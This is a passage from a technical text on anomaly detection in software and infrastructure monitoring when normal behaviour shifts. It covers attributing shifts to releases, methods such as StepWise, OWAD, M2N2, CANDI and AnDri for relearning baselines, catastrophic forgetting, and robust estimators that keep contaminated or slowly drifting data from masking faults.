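Suppose 20 of the web service's servers get a release that stores copies of popular pages. Traffic on each falls from 100 to 75 requests a minute, while traffic on each of the others falls from 100 to 95 because of a public holiday. The estimated effect of the release is (75 − 100) − (95 − 100), or −20 requests a minute.

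The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Staged releases can break that assumption because the most active users often get a new feature first, as freeCodeCamp notes. Spillover, when a change to one group affects the other, is also a problem. Microsoft accounts for it when designing experiments on products whose users work together. Spillover also occurs when operators move traffic between servers. If they move 20 requests a minute from each updated server to an unchanged one, the updated servers fall from 100 to 80, the unchanged ones rise from 100 to 120, and the estimated effect is −40, twice the real one.

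In large systems, it may be hard to find servers that a change did not affect. *Aegis* (Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) notes that a change to one component of Microsoft's cloud can affect others, even in different layers of the system. If a release goes to every server at once, there are no unchanged servers left for comparison.

### StepWise at the search engine Sogou

In *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe a system they built, StepWise, which combines records, comparisons and human judgement. They tested a prototype at Sogou, a Chinese search engine that monitored measures such as page views and response times on tens of thousands of servers. Sogou's metrics shifted more than 3,000 times a day, and operators expected over 80% of those shifts. For instance, when they spread a service over more servers,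 they expected page views on each server to drop within minutes.

StepWise first has to detect the shift. It compares the pattern of readings in neighbouring windows and gives each moment a change score. To avoid setting a separate threshold by hand for each metric, it uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values of almost any distribution behave. If t is a score that 98% of scores stay below, then

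P(score > t + x) ≈ 0.02 × (1 + γx / σ)^(−1/γ)

StepWise estimates γ and σ from the data and uses the formula to flag scores too high to plausibly occur by chance. Of the shifts it reported, 91% were real, and it found 90% of all real shifts. The same change score with a hand-set threshold performed about as well, but setting the threshold took operators roughly 15 minutes per metric.

In the second stage, attribution, StepWise takes software changes from the company's logs and uses difference-in-differences to test whether one of them caused the shift. An operator then decides whether the shift was expected, because a bug or a wrong setting may have caused it. If the shift was unexpected, the operators undo the software change, and the metric should return to its old pattern.

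The operator's decision is essential at Sogou because the cause of a shift is weak evidence of whether anyone intended it. Ma and colleagues attribute 95% of shifts to software changes and the other 5% to holidays. Operators presumably expect holidays, so software changes must have caused nearly all the unexpected shifts as well as most of the expected ones. Knowing the cause mainly helps the operator identify which change to ask about.

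If the shift was expected, StepWise adapts. It relies on the observation that a metric's new daily pattern is usually a stretched or shrunken copy of the old one:

1. Take the readings since the shift and, for each, the median reading at the same time of day before the shift.
2. Fit a straight line that converts new readings into old ones, using a regression method that limits the influence of outliers.
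3. Convert each new reading with this line and give the result to the existing detector, whose settings stay the same.
4. Repeat the fit for a day as more readings arrive.

For example, if spreading the web service over more servers lowers normal traffic on each from 100 to 60 requests a minute, StepWise multiplies new readings by 100/60. A reading of 78 then becomes 130, which reaches the old alarm limit. StepWise first adapts about six minutes after the shift, and detecting the shift takes nearly all of that time.

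Ma and colleagues tested StepWise on 288 metrics over six months. The data contained 282 expected shifts and 52 unexpected ones, all of which operators had checked. Seven common detectors ran with and without StepWise. The results for one of them, which compares each reading with a moving average, are typical:

| | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an upward shift | 49% | 65% | 56% |
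| After it, without StepWise | 12% | 100% | 22% |
| After it, with StepWise | 50% | 93% | 65% |
| Before a downward shift | 63% | 83% | 72% |
| After it, without StepWise | 90% | 19% | 31% |
| After it, with StepWise | 61% | 91% | 73% |

The F-score here is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Without adaptation, upward shifts caused many false alarms and downward shifts hid real anomalies, as happened with the web service's fixed alarm.

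Ma and colleagues report an average gain in F-score of 206%. One detector that rose from 5% to 48% greatly raises this average, which is the mean of 13 percentage gains. The median gain is 135%. Averaged over all seven detectors and both directions, the F-score was about 69% before the shifts. After them, it was 29% without StepWise and 70% with it, almost exactly its earlier level.

Precision after downward shifts was lower with StepWise than without it for five of the seven detectors. Unadapted detectors raise few alarms after a downward shift, so some decrease in precision was likely. The conversion may also add false alarms, because it magnifies random variation. If the web service's counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation falls only from 10 to 7.7 when the mean falls from 100 to 60. Multiplying by 100/60 then increases the standard deviation to 12.9, which raises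 the false alarm rate from 0.135% to about 1%.

Ma and colleagues compared StepWise with no adaptation, an easy standard to beat, and counted a whole anomalous period as caught if a detector flagged any moment in it. More importantly, they measured how well StepWise detects shifts and adapts to them, but not how often its attributions or the operators' decisions were right. The 206% gain therefore shows how much detection performance an operator can recover after correctly identifying a shift as legitimate.

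### How reliable people's judgement is

A person can use knowledge that no log contains, such as a conversation with a customer, but people often judge from charts of the same data the detector uses. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, asked 14 specialists to mark suspicious changes in 1,500 series of software performance measurements. The specialists largely agreed, though their judgments were still somewhat subjective, and earlier studies had found experts less consistent. Their agreement is good evidence that the measurements changed, but not that anyone intended the change.

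Security analysts make a similar judgement to deciding whether a change was intended when they decide whether an alarm indicates a real problem. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked which ones indicated true security problems. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly.

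The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 participants, but it helps estimate how useful a person's verdict is. Suppose that 20 of 100 shifts are harmful and that an analyst is right about 83% of shifts of either kind. The analyst then accepts about 66 of the 80 legitimate shifts and 3 of the 20 harmful ones, so about 5% of the accepted shifts are harmful, compared with 20% of all shifts. The check is clearly useful, but some faults still get through. Since the explanations were less reliable than the verdicts, an operator should also ask for evidence that another person can check, such as a work order number.

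The people who make a change know best what they intended, but they can misjudge its effects. In one case at Microsoft, Gandalf linked failures in one part of Azure to an update of a different service, which handles customers' requests for computing resources. Based on past experience, the team responsible for the update considered the failures unrelated, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's warning. After Gandalf issued a second warning at the next stage of the release, the team investigated and found that its update had caused the failures.

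### Authorised and harmless changes

Operators authorise actions, such as installing a release, but a baseline describes the effects, which can include some that nobody approved. In DORA's survey of software professionals, *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development*, about 64% of respondents said that more than 8% of their organisation's changes degraded the service and needed a fix.

Stricter approval may not help much. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that formal review by people outside the team is associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review which found that firms' change advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some boards had rejected none in 2019. The approval rate may be high because most proposals are sound, but an approval that almost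 every change receives cannot do much to distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones.

Several outages in November 2026 began with authorised work. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, an internal network of the US National Security Agency went down while staff were urgently installing security patches. Routine telecommunications maintenance overloaded old routers, which led to flights being halted nationwide. Microsoft attributed its outage to an earlier upgrade of network capacity, as Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports. In all three cases, a maintenance record could have explained the sudden change in the data. A detector that relearned its baseline because of that record would have accepted an outage as normal.

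The operator therefore has to ask separately whether someone authorised the change and whether it does harm:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Relearn the baseline | Repair or undo the change, and keep the old baseline meanwhile |
| Not authorised | Find out who made the change, then approve or undo it | Treat it as a fault or an attack |

A record is more useful if it lists the expected effects in advance. If the record for the web service's new release lists a fall in traffic from 100 to about 75 requests a minute and no change in error rates, the operator can check both predictions. A fall to 40, or a rise in errors, would need its own explanation even though the release was authorised.

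Gandalf lets users specify some of the effects they expect from a change. For example, one type of operating-system update normally restarts machines, so developers can give restarts a weight of zero during the update, which makes Gandalf ignore them. This prevents false alarms, but it also hides restarts caused by crashes from the update. A narrower rule could allow each machine one restart within a set time and still flag a second one.

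## Ways of relearning the baseline

If a change was authorised and does no harm, the operator can relearn the baseline from data gathered since the change. Methods differ in how much of the old baseline they keep, though few discard it entirely. The right amount depends on what the change altered and whether the old conditions will return.

### What each method keeps and discards

| Method | Keeps | Discards |
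|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating the threshold | The learned model | The old threshold |
| Rescaling the inputs | The model and the threshold | The change in level or scale |
| Retraining on everything | All data, old and new | Nothing |
| Retraining on a recent window | The latest days or weeks | All older data |
| Exponential forgetting | A running summary of all data | Old data, a little at a time |
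| Incremental updating | The model's parameters, as a starting point | Whatever the new training overwrites |
| Storing several baselines | Every past baseline | Nothing |

Recalibration takes the least work. When the web service's normal traffic rises from 100 to 125 requests a minute, the operator only has to raise the alarm threshold from 130 to 155, and the detector again catches 69% of faulty readings with a false alarm rate of 0.135%. Burger's procedure for setting a threshold from the data requires 740 normal readings for that rate, or about 12 hours of traffic.

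Recalibration fails if the old model no longer scores faults higher than healthy readings. For example, traffic may fall to 75 while the detector still scores each reading by its distance from 100 in either direction. The operator then has to widen the limits to 45 and 155 to bring the false alarm rate back to 0.135%. Faulty readings of about 110 lie well inside those limits, so the detector almost never flags them.

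Rescaling converts new readings to the old scale without changing the model or threshold. StepWise, the system tested at Sogou, does this with a fitted straight line. Subtracting a moving average is a simpler version. Both suit a change in level that leaves the pattern, such as the shape of a daily cycle, intact. Neither helps if a new release moves the busiest hour from noon to midnight.

Retraining on all the data mixes readings from two normal levels. Suppose the operator fits one normal distribution to 90 days of traffic around 100 and 10 days around 125. The mean is 102.5 and the standard deviation is 12.5, so the three-sigma alarm is at 140. About 6.7% of current readings exceed that, or 96 a day. Once the record holds 90 days of each level, the alarm is at about 160 and false alarms are rare, but the detector catches only about 48% of faulty readings instead of 69%. A nearest-neighbour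 baseline can represent both levels separately, but it permanently accepts readings around 100 as normal, even if they would now mean that the new customer has lost its connection.

A window of recent data drops the old data completely by a known date. With a ten-day window, the alarm threshold is also 140 one day after the rise, because a tenth of the window is new, but it reaches 155 after ten days. The drawback is that the window contains no data from last December.

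Exponential forgetting has no such cut-off. It updates the mean with each reading x:

μₜ = γ μₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) xₜ

The weight of an old reading shrinks by the factor γ at every step. With γ = 0.999 and one reading a minute, the weight halves about every 11.5 hours. After the rise to 125, the mean reaches 112.5 in 11.5 hours and 124 in a little over two days. The detector has to store only the current mean, but the mean also adjusts to a lasting fault at the same speed.

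Incremental updating continues training a model from its current parameters, using only new data. This saves time and storage, especially with large neural networks, but it can erase what the model had learned.

Storing several baselines, such as the web service's separate ones for day and night, avoids that loss if the operator or the software can tell which one applies.

### Catastrophic forgetting

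Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a model learned from earlier data when it trains on new data. It happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned. Each training step changes them to reduce the error on the new data, even if this increases the error on the old data.

Updating a model only on recent data can overwrite a relationship that will hold again later. Suppose a model with one parameter, *a*, predicts an online shop's processor load, in percent, as *a* times the number of requests per minute. For most of the year *a* is 0.5, so 100 requests a minute produce a load of 50%. In December most visitors look at a few popular pages, which take less work, and *a* is 0.3. If the operator updates the model on December's data alone, *a* becomes 0.3. In January the model predicts a load of 30% for 100 requests a minute, so a healthy load of 50%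 looks anomalous, and a fault that cut the load to 30% would look normal. A larger network can represent both relationships, but training it only on December's data does nothing to preserve the earlier one.

Forgetting old conditions does no harm if they never return. The KW51 bridge will not go back to its defective connections, so its detector doesn't need a baseline that covers them. But if conditions recur, as with a shop's December rush or a bridge that freezes every winter, a detector that forgets them will raise the same false alarms each time they return.

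Continual anomaly detection is the study of detectors that adapt to new conditions while still working under earlier ones. Researchers usually measure their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal observation. AUROC is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating the threshold cannot change it. If a detector's AUROC under some condition was 90% at its best and is 60% after training on later conditions, the loss is 30 percentage points. The forgetting measure is the average of these losses over the earlier conditions.

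*Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo, 2026) compares four ways of relearning, using records of network traffic. The traffic was divided into regimes with different normal behaviour, and detectors were trained on one regime after another, in six different orders. The next table shows the results for a variational autoencoder, with the average AUROC on the regimes learned so far before the slash and the forgetting measure after it.

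| Training data | Six regimes (CICIDS2017) | Five regimes (CIC-UNSW-NB15) | Thirteen regimes (three data sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regime only | 59.3 / 31.0 | 54.5 / 34.4 | 42.9 / 46.7 |
| New regime plus stored samples of old ones | 85.2 / 7.4 | 83.0 / 9.8 | 82.6 / 9.5 |
| All data so far | 74.5 / 6.4 | 84.4 / 3.2 | 75.9 / 9.1 |
| A separate model for each regime | 97.0 / 0 | 96.3 / 0 | 95.6 / 0 |

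Plain incremental updating did little better than guessing with five or six regimes and worse than guessing with thirteen. Replay, which adds a fixed number of stored observations from earlier regimes, prevented most of the forgetting and beat training on all the data in two of the three cases. Faber and colleagues attribute replay's advantage over training on all the data to the unequal sizes of the regimes. In the set of thirteen, the largest had about 653,000 training observations and the smallest about 1,700, so a model trained on everything learned mostly about the large ones.

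The separate models did best by far, but Faber and colleagues told the system which regime each observation came from, and a working detector would often have to guess. They also removed regimes that a detector trained on other regimes could already handle. The remaining regimes had unusually little in common, so the tests exaggerate how much a detector would ordinarily forget. Losses should be smaller in systems that change only slightly from month to month.

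Results on photographs of manufactured products are similar. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested DINOSaur, a detector whose feature extractor (the network that turns an image into a list of numbers) stays fixed after its initial training. DINOSaur showed no forgetting as new kinds of product were added. PatchCore, which uses replay, lost only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the colour or sharpness of the images drifted instead, PatchCore got slightly better on the earlier images as training went on. Low forgetting alone is not enough to recommend a method, because a poor detector has little performance to lose. Another detector, IUF, also seemed to improve on earlier products, but it was hardly better than guessing at any point.

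*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark covering several industrial image collections, found that performance depends on the structure of the sequence of changes as well as on the detector. A method that does well on one sequence of products may therefore do worse on another, so operators should test it on the order of changes they expect.

### OWAD: a few labels and a restrained update

Replay preserves all old knowledge equally, including what a legitimate change has made obsolete. OWAD, which Han and colleagues built for security monitoring, is designed to separate the obsolete knowledge from what is still valid. It compares old observations that people have already checked with new ones that may include anomalies.

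1. **Calibrate the scores.** The outputs of a neural detector often bunch together, for example between 0.9 and 1.0, where a high value means "normal". OWAD replaces each output with the share of old normal observations that have a lower one. A calibrated output of 0.8 means that 80% of normal observations looked less normal than this one. The order stays the same, so calibration adds and removes no alarms.
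2. **Test for a shift.** OWAD makes a histogram of the calibrated outputs in each set and measures how much the two differ. A permutation test then shuffles the observations between the sets many times and measures the difference again after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, OWAD concludes that normal behaviour has shifted.
3. **Select observations to label.** OWAD looks for a mixture of old and new observations that reproduces the new histogram, using as many old ones and as few new ones as possible. People then label the selected new observations and remove any anomalies. The old observations left out of the mixture are those that no longer look typical.
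4. **Update the network.** OWAD trains the network on the selected observations, with a penalty for changing parameters that still matter.

The histograms in the second step are compared by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log(P(b) / Q(b))

P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of the two sets that fall in bin b, and D is zero if the histograms are identical. The third step gives every observation a weight m between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of three terms. The first is the divergence D between the new histogram and that of the weighted mixture. The second grows as the mixture includes more new observations or drops more old ones, since only the new ones need labelling. The last pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so that it is clear which observations are selected.

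The loss for the fourth step is

L′(θ*) = L(θ*) + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

L(θ*) is the detector's ordinary training loss, which falls as the network fits the selected observations better. θᵢ is the value of parameter i before the update and θ*ᵢ is its value afterwards, so the squared difference grows as the parameter moves away from its old value. Ωᵢ is the parameter's importance, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Moving a parameter with an importance of 10 adds 100 times as much to the penalty as moving one with an importance of 0.1 by the same amount.

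OWAD estimates the importance from the old observations:

Ωᵢ = average of m(x) · (∂ℓ(x) / ∂θᵢ)²

ℓ(x) is the squared size of the network's output for observation x, and its derivative measures how strongly that output depends on parameter i. The weight m(x) comes from the third step. Old observations that are no longer typical have low weights, so parameters that matter only for them can change freely. UNLEARN, an earlier method with a similar penalty, treats all old observations alike, so it also protects outdated knowledge.

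Han and colleagues tested OWAD on 214 days of logs from a BlueGene/L supercomputer. The detector, DeepLog, predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among its nine most likely candidates. At the first update, each method could use labels for up to 30% of the new observations. Many log entries were identical, so this meant checking fewer than a thousand.

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
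|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 105 | 0.68 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 |

OWAD was the only method that reduced both false alarms (by 38%) and misses (by 11%). TRANSCENDENT, which Han and colleagues adapted from malware detection, had almost as few false alarms as OWAD but missed more than four times as many anomalies.

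Without further updates, OWAD's F1 score had fallen to 0.65 two collection periods later, compared with 0.42 for a detector with no update. The penalty on important parameters improved the F1 score by about 2%, which is only a small part of the gain. The labels came from the data set's own records. An analyst who mislabels some entries would teach the detector those mistakes, and Han and colleagues left the effect of wrong labels to future work.

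OWAD was also tested on the control systems of a Chinese power grid, with logs from October 2021 to February 2022. Each device had its own DeepLog detector, and an analyst checked the alarms. The table gives the number of false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
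| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD found no shift on device A and clear shifts on devices B and C. On device B, the number of users and the pattern of file transfers had changed. On device C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services started after a reboot. The observations OWAD selected helped the researchers find these causes. For one device, it selected about 200 log entries, which an operator labeled and explained in half an hour.

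The update reduced device C's false alarms in week 18 from 3,103 to 98. Nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained, so the test could not measure missed anomalies, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored better than OWAD. The supercomputer test makes it more plausible that OWAD could still detect anomalies after an update, but that test used different logs with different faults.

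### Letting the detector choose its own training data

Even half an hour of labelling per device adds up for an operator with thousands of devices. *When Model Meets New Normals* (Kim, Park and Choo, 2023) describes M2N2, a method that needs no labels. It combines rescaling, exponential forgetting and incremental updating, all from the catalogue above. M2N2 uses an autoencoder and processes readings in windows of length w.

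First, M2N2 updates an estimate of the trend:

μₜ = γ μₜ₋w + (1 − γ) μ̂

where μ̂ is the average of the latest window. It subtracts this trend from the readings before the autoencoder tries to rebuild them and adds it back afterwards. Next, M2N2 compares each reading's error with the threshold and treats readings below it as normal. It then adjusts the autoencoder's parameters to rebuild those readings better, and ignores the rest.

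The trend uses all readings, including those that the detector flags. A trend based only on accepted readings would miss a large jump, as would a drift test run only on those readings. Including the flagged readings lets the trend follow the jump, after which the autoencoder can recognise healthy readings again.

The trend and the parameter updates depend on each other. On one telemetry record from the Mars Science Laboratory, the plain autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.26. Adding only the trend lowered the score to 0.22, and adding only the parameter updates lowered it to 0.02, but adding both raised it to 0.44. Without the trend, the updates probably fitted the network more and more closely to the readings from before the shift.

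The other tests used data from water plants, servers, spacecraft, card payments and Yahoo services, most of them chosen because normal behaviour had shifted a lot. M2N2 raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 83% to 89% on data from a water treatment test plant and from 37% to 97% on one Yahoo record. It made no difference on card payments, where normal behaviour had shifted little.

Results were much weaker on AnoShift, a benchmark built from ten years of Kyoto University network traffic. For the last two years, M2N2 raised AUROC from 21% to 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. An anomaly was therefore more likely to score below a normal record than above it, and changing the threshold could not fix this.

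M2N2 assumes that most incoming data is normal, which was probably false in those two years because the traffic came from honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. Another detector in the comparison, SO-GAAL, performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 49%. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.93 for anomalies and 0.11 for normal records. For a detector that guesses, this area equals the share of records in the class being detected, so roughly nine in ten records were probably attacks. On such data, M2N2's trend mostly reflects attack traffic.

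Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, criticise M2N2 for learning only from readings that already look normal. After a shift, the most informative observations are the healthy ones that the detector flags by mistake. CANDI looks for them as follows:

1. Before deployment, it runs the detector on data known to be normal and stores the autoencoder's codes for the observations that cause false alarms.
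2. When the detector flags a new observation, CANDI compares its code with the stored ones, using the Mahalanobis distance.
3. If the new code is very close to a stored one, CANDI treats the alarm as false and learns from the observation. It also learns from some accepted observations with middling scores.

CANDI leaves the original autoencoder unchanged and trains only small modules that adjust its inputs and outputs, which limits forgetting. It used less than 2% of the incoming data for training. On one server, it raised AUROC from 72% to 87%, while M2N2 reached 77%. At the water plant, both methods reached 89%.

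On another server, M2N2 lowered AUROC from 88.3% to 86.4% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of known normal data, but raised it to 90.1% when the threshold was set to flag 0.5%. AUROC does not normally depend on the threshold, but here the threshold also determines which readings M2N2 learns from, so a poor choice can make the model itself worse. CANDI's scores on this server hardly changed with the threshold, but CANDI can recognise a false alarm only if the new behaviour resembles something that was already unusual but normal before the change.

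### Switching normal patterns on and off

M2N2 and CANDI each maintain one description of normal behaviour. AnDri, the system presented in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025), instead keeps a collection of normal patterns and switches them on and off. The paper gives the example of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The signal has a slow, regular rhythm while a person stands and a faster one with larger swings while they run. Both are normal, but a sudden rapid and uncoordinated heartbeat during the run may indicate a rhythm disorder.

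AnDri cuts the signal into short segments, groups those that are similar in shape and close together in time, and uses the average of each group as a normal pattern. Grouping by time lets AnDri find a normal pattern that is common for an hour but rare over a whole month, which a method based on overall frequency might flag as an anomaly.

Each pattern has two thresholds. The distance threshold τ is the average distance between the pattern and the segments in its group, plus three standard deviations. AnDri uses it to calculate how well a new segment at distance d matches the pattern:

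match = 1 if d ≤ τ, and e^(−η(d − τ)) otherwise

The constant η sets how quickly the match weakens beyond the threshold. A pattern is active while its average match over the latest window is at or above its frequency threshold, which is the lowest average match it had in any window of the same length in its training data.

AnDri scores each segment by its distance from the nearest *active* pattern. When a person starts to run, the running pattern becomes active and the standing pattern soon switches off. A running rhythm then scores low, though it would score high if the person had been standing still. When the run ends, AnDri reactivates the stored standing pattern without relearning it. The first few segments after each transition can still cause false alarms, because a pattern needs time to become active. An operator who can wait a little longer for each result can avoid many of them.

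If no pattern is active, AnDri groups the latest segments and looks for a new pattern. It adds one if the group is large enough and differs from every stored pattern. Otherwise it treats the segments as anomalies.

Park and colleagues used the heart signal only as an illustration. They tested AnDri on six other datasets and compared it with several detectors, including CANDI. The F1 scores in the table are each method's highest at any threshold, so an operator who had to set the threshold in advance would probably get lower scores.

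| Data | AnDri: AUROC | CANDI: AUROC | AnDri: best F1 | CANDI: best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in Canada | 88% | 68% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Road traffic in California | 82% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Cloud servers and traffic (NAB) | 77% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Air temperature | 96% | 73% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Company servers (SMD) | 89% | 91% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated system (CATS) | 69% | 69% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

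AnDri did better on the first four collections, which record one measurement at a time and often return to earlier patterns. The last two have many related measurements. AnDri analyses each separately and so misses unusual combinations, whereas CANDI examines them together. Even where AnDri did best, its F1 scores were low, so many of its alarms would be false or it would miss many anomalies.

AnDri relies on anomalies being too few or too varied to form a group. By default, a group must contain at least 1% of the data. In a month of readings taken every minute, that is about seven hours, so a retry loop that repeats the same pattern for longer could be classified as normal. Lowering the minimum makes this more likely, and at one rainfall station, small values caused AnDri to classify short bursts of abnormal rain as normal. Raising the minimum protects against such mistakes but can exclude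 brief legitimate behaviour from the normal patterns.

M2N2 therefore depends on anomalies having little effect on the average, while AnDri depends on similar anomalies being rare. Suppose the retry loop affects 5% of the web service's readings and adds 35 requests to each. The average rises by only 1.75 requests, so M2N2's trend barely moves, but AnDri may find enough similar segments to learn the loop as normal. If many unrelated faults affected half the readings instead, M2N2's trend would shift substantially, but AnDri might find no common pattern among them.

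## How relearning can hide real anomalies

Every method of relearning a baseline treats some recent data as normal. If that data contains faults, the new baseline may accept similar faults in future. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes this effect as masking, where anomalies distort the estimates so much that a detector based on them can no longer find the anomalies. Masking can happen when the operator relearns the baseline from data that already contains faults, or when a fault grows so slowly that a self-updating baseline follows it.

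### Faults in the relearning data

The web service's normal traffic is now 125 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. From clean data, the operator would set the alarm at 155 and catch 69% of readings from the retry loop, which brings traffic to about 160. Suppose instead that a tenth of the relearning data comes from the loop. The mean moves towards the faulty readings:

μ = 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 160 = 128.5

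The variance now includes the distance between the two groups as well as the variation within them:

σ² = 10² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 35² = 210.25

The standard deviation is therefore 14.5, and the three-sigma alarm is at 128.5 + 3 × 14.5 = 172. The detector now misses most of the fault:

P(reading > 172 during the fault) = P(z > (172 − 160) / 10) = P(z > 1.2) ≈ 0.12

The alarm threshold is 17 requests too high. The shifted mean accounts for 3.5 of these and the wider spread for 13.5. False alarms fall to about one every year and a half, so the operator may think the update went well.

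A tenth is a plausible share because operators often relearn from little data after a change. About 12 hours of traffic can be enough to reset the threshold, and a loop that runs for 75 minutes makes up about a tenth of that. It would make up about 0.01% of a full year of data.

Even the data used to compare detectors is often contaminated with anomalies. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports anomalies in the training data for 122 of the 259 records in a Yahoo collection. In another collection, about 74% of the training windows contained anomalies, although the share of anomalous readings can be much lower. If 1.3% of readings are anomalous and they occur independently, nearly three quarters of 100-reading windows contain at least one.

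In a small sample, a single bad value can escape detection. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the example of five length measurements, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28, the fourth of which has a misplaced decimal point. Its z-score is only 1.79, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to calculate the score. In a sample of n readings, no z-score can exceed (n − 1) / √n, so a three-sigma rule can never flag anything in a sample of ten or fewer.

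### Faults that grow slowly

A baseline that updates itself can mask a fault even if it was clean to begin with. Suppose the baseline moves a fraction r of the way towards each new reading:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + r (xₜ − μₜ₋₁)

This is exponential forgetting with γ = 1 − r. Let gₜ = xₜ − μₜ₋₁ be the gap between a new reading and the baseline before the update. If a fault raises the readings by s each time, the gap grows by s while the update closes a fraction r of it:

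gₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) gₜ + s

The gap settles where these two effects cancel out, at r g = s, so the baseline ends up trailing the readings by a fixed amount:

g = s / r

The alarm sounds when a reading is more than 3σ above the baseline. If s / r is less than 3σ, or equivalently

s < 3σr

then the average reading never reaches the alarm, however long the fault continues.

For the web service, with σ = 10 and r = 0.001, the limit is 0.03 requests per reading, or about 43 requests a day. Suppose a faulty client program spreads from customer to customer and adds 5 requests a minute to traffic each day. The baseline trails traffic by about 3.5 requests a minute. Some readings still exceed the alarm threshold by chance, about six a day compared with the usual two, but that number is the same after a month, when traffic has risen by 150 requests a minute.

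Corrosion is slower still. The simplified bridge has a first natural frequency of 4.00 Hz at freezing point, and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz after correction for temperature. With hourly readings and r = 0.001, the baseline can follow any decline slower than 0.00006 Hz an hour, or about 0.5 Hz a year, closely enough to keep the average reading within the three-sigma limit. Corrosion that lowers the frequency by 0.1 Hz a year leaves a gap of about 0.01 Hz between the average reading and the baseline, or half a standard deviation. After five years the frequency is 3.50 Hz, which corresponds to a 23% loss of stiffness if the mass has not changed. With a fixed baseline, the average reading would have reached the three-sigma limit after about seven months.

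A moving window has the same weakness. The mean of the last ten days trails a steady rise by about five days' growth, so the average reading stays below the web service's alarm if traffic rises by less than 6 requests a day. Reducing r in a self-updating baseline allows slower rises to trigger the alarm, but the baseline also takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. With r = 0.0001, the largest daily rise that keeps the average reading below the alarm falls to about 4 requests, but the baseline takes almost five days to cover half of a legitimate jump, compared with 11.5 hours at the earlier value of r.

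Many video monitoring systems learn what the background of a scene looks like and flag whatever differs from it. Senior, Tian and Lu (2010) describe how an adaptive system absorbs a slow or stopped object into the background piece by piece. When the object leaves, the system flags the empty space because its background still contains the object. An attacker can also exploit a baseline that updates itself.

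### Estimates that resist contamination

Robust estimators limit the effect of contamination by fitting the majority of the data. The simplest replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Among the five length measurements, the one with the misplaced decimal point then gets a score of about 1,278 instead of 1.79.

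In the web service's contaminated data, half of all readings lie below the median. Nearly all of these are healthy, so 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6%, of healthy readings fall below the median, which puts it at 126.4. Half of all readings lie within 7.71 of the median, so the MAD is 1.4826 × 7.71 = 11.43 and the alarm threshold is 126.4 + 3 × 11.43 = 160.7. The detector catches 47% of faulty readings, four times as many as with the mean and standard deviation.

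With several measurements, the minimum covariance determinant, or MCD, does a similar job. It looks for the most compact group of h observations, where h is at least half of the data, and estimates the mean and covariance matrix from that group alone. The determinant of the covariance matrix measures how compact the group is. Hubert and colleagues describe a fast search:

1. Draw a few observations at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
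2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of every observation from that mean, and keep the h closest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance matrix from those h observations and repeat the second step. The determinant can only fall or stay the same, so the search stops when it no longer changes.
4. Start again from many other random draws and keep the group with the smallest determinant.

A final factor corrects for the missing outer observations. With one measurement, the method finds the half of the readings with the smallest variance. In the web service's data that half is centred on 125:

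| Estimates from | Centre | Spread | Alarm above | Faulty readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 125 | 10 | 155 | 69% |
| Contaminated data: mean and standard deviation | 128.5 | 14.5 | 172 | 12% |
| Contaminated data: median and MAD | 126.4 | 11.4 | 161 | 47% |
| Contaminated data: MCD with half the readings | 125 | 11.2 | 159 | 55% |

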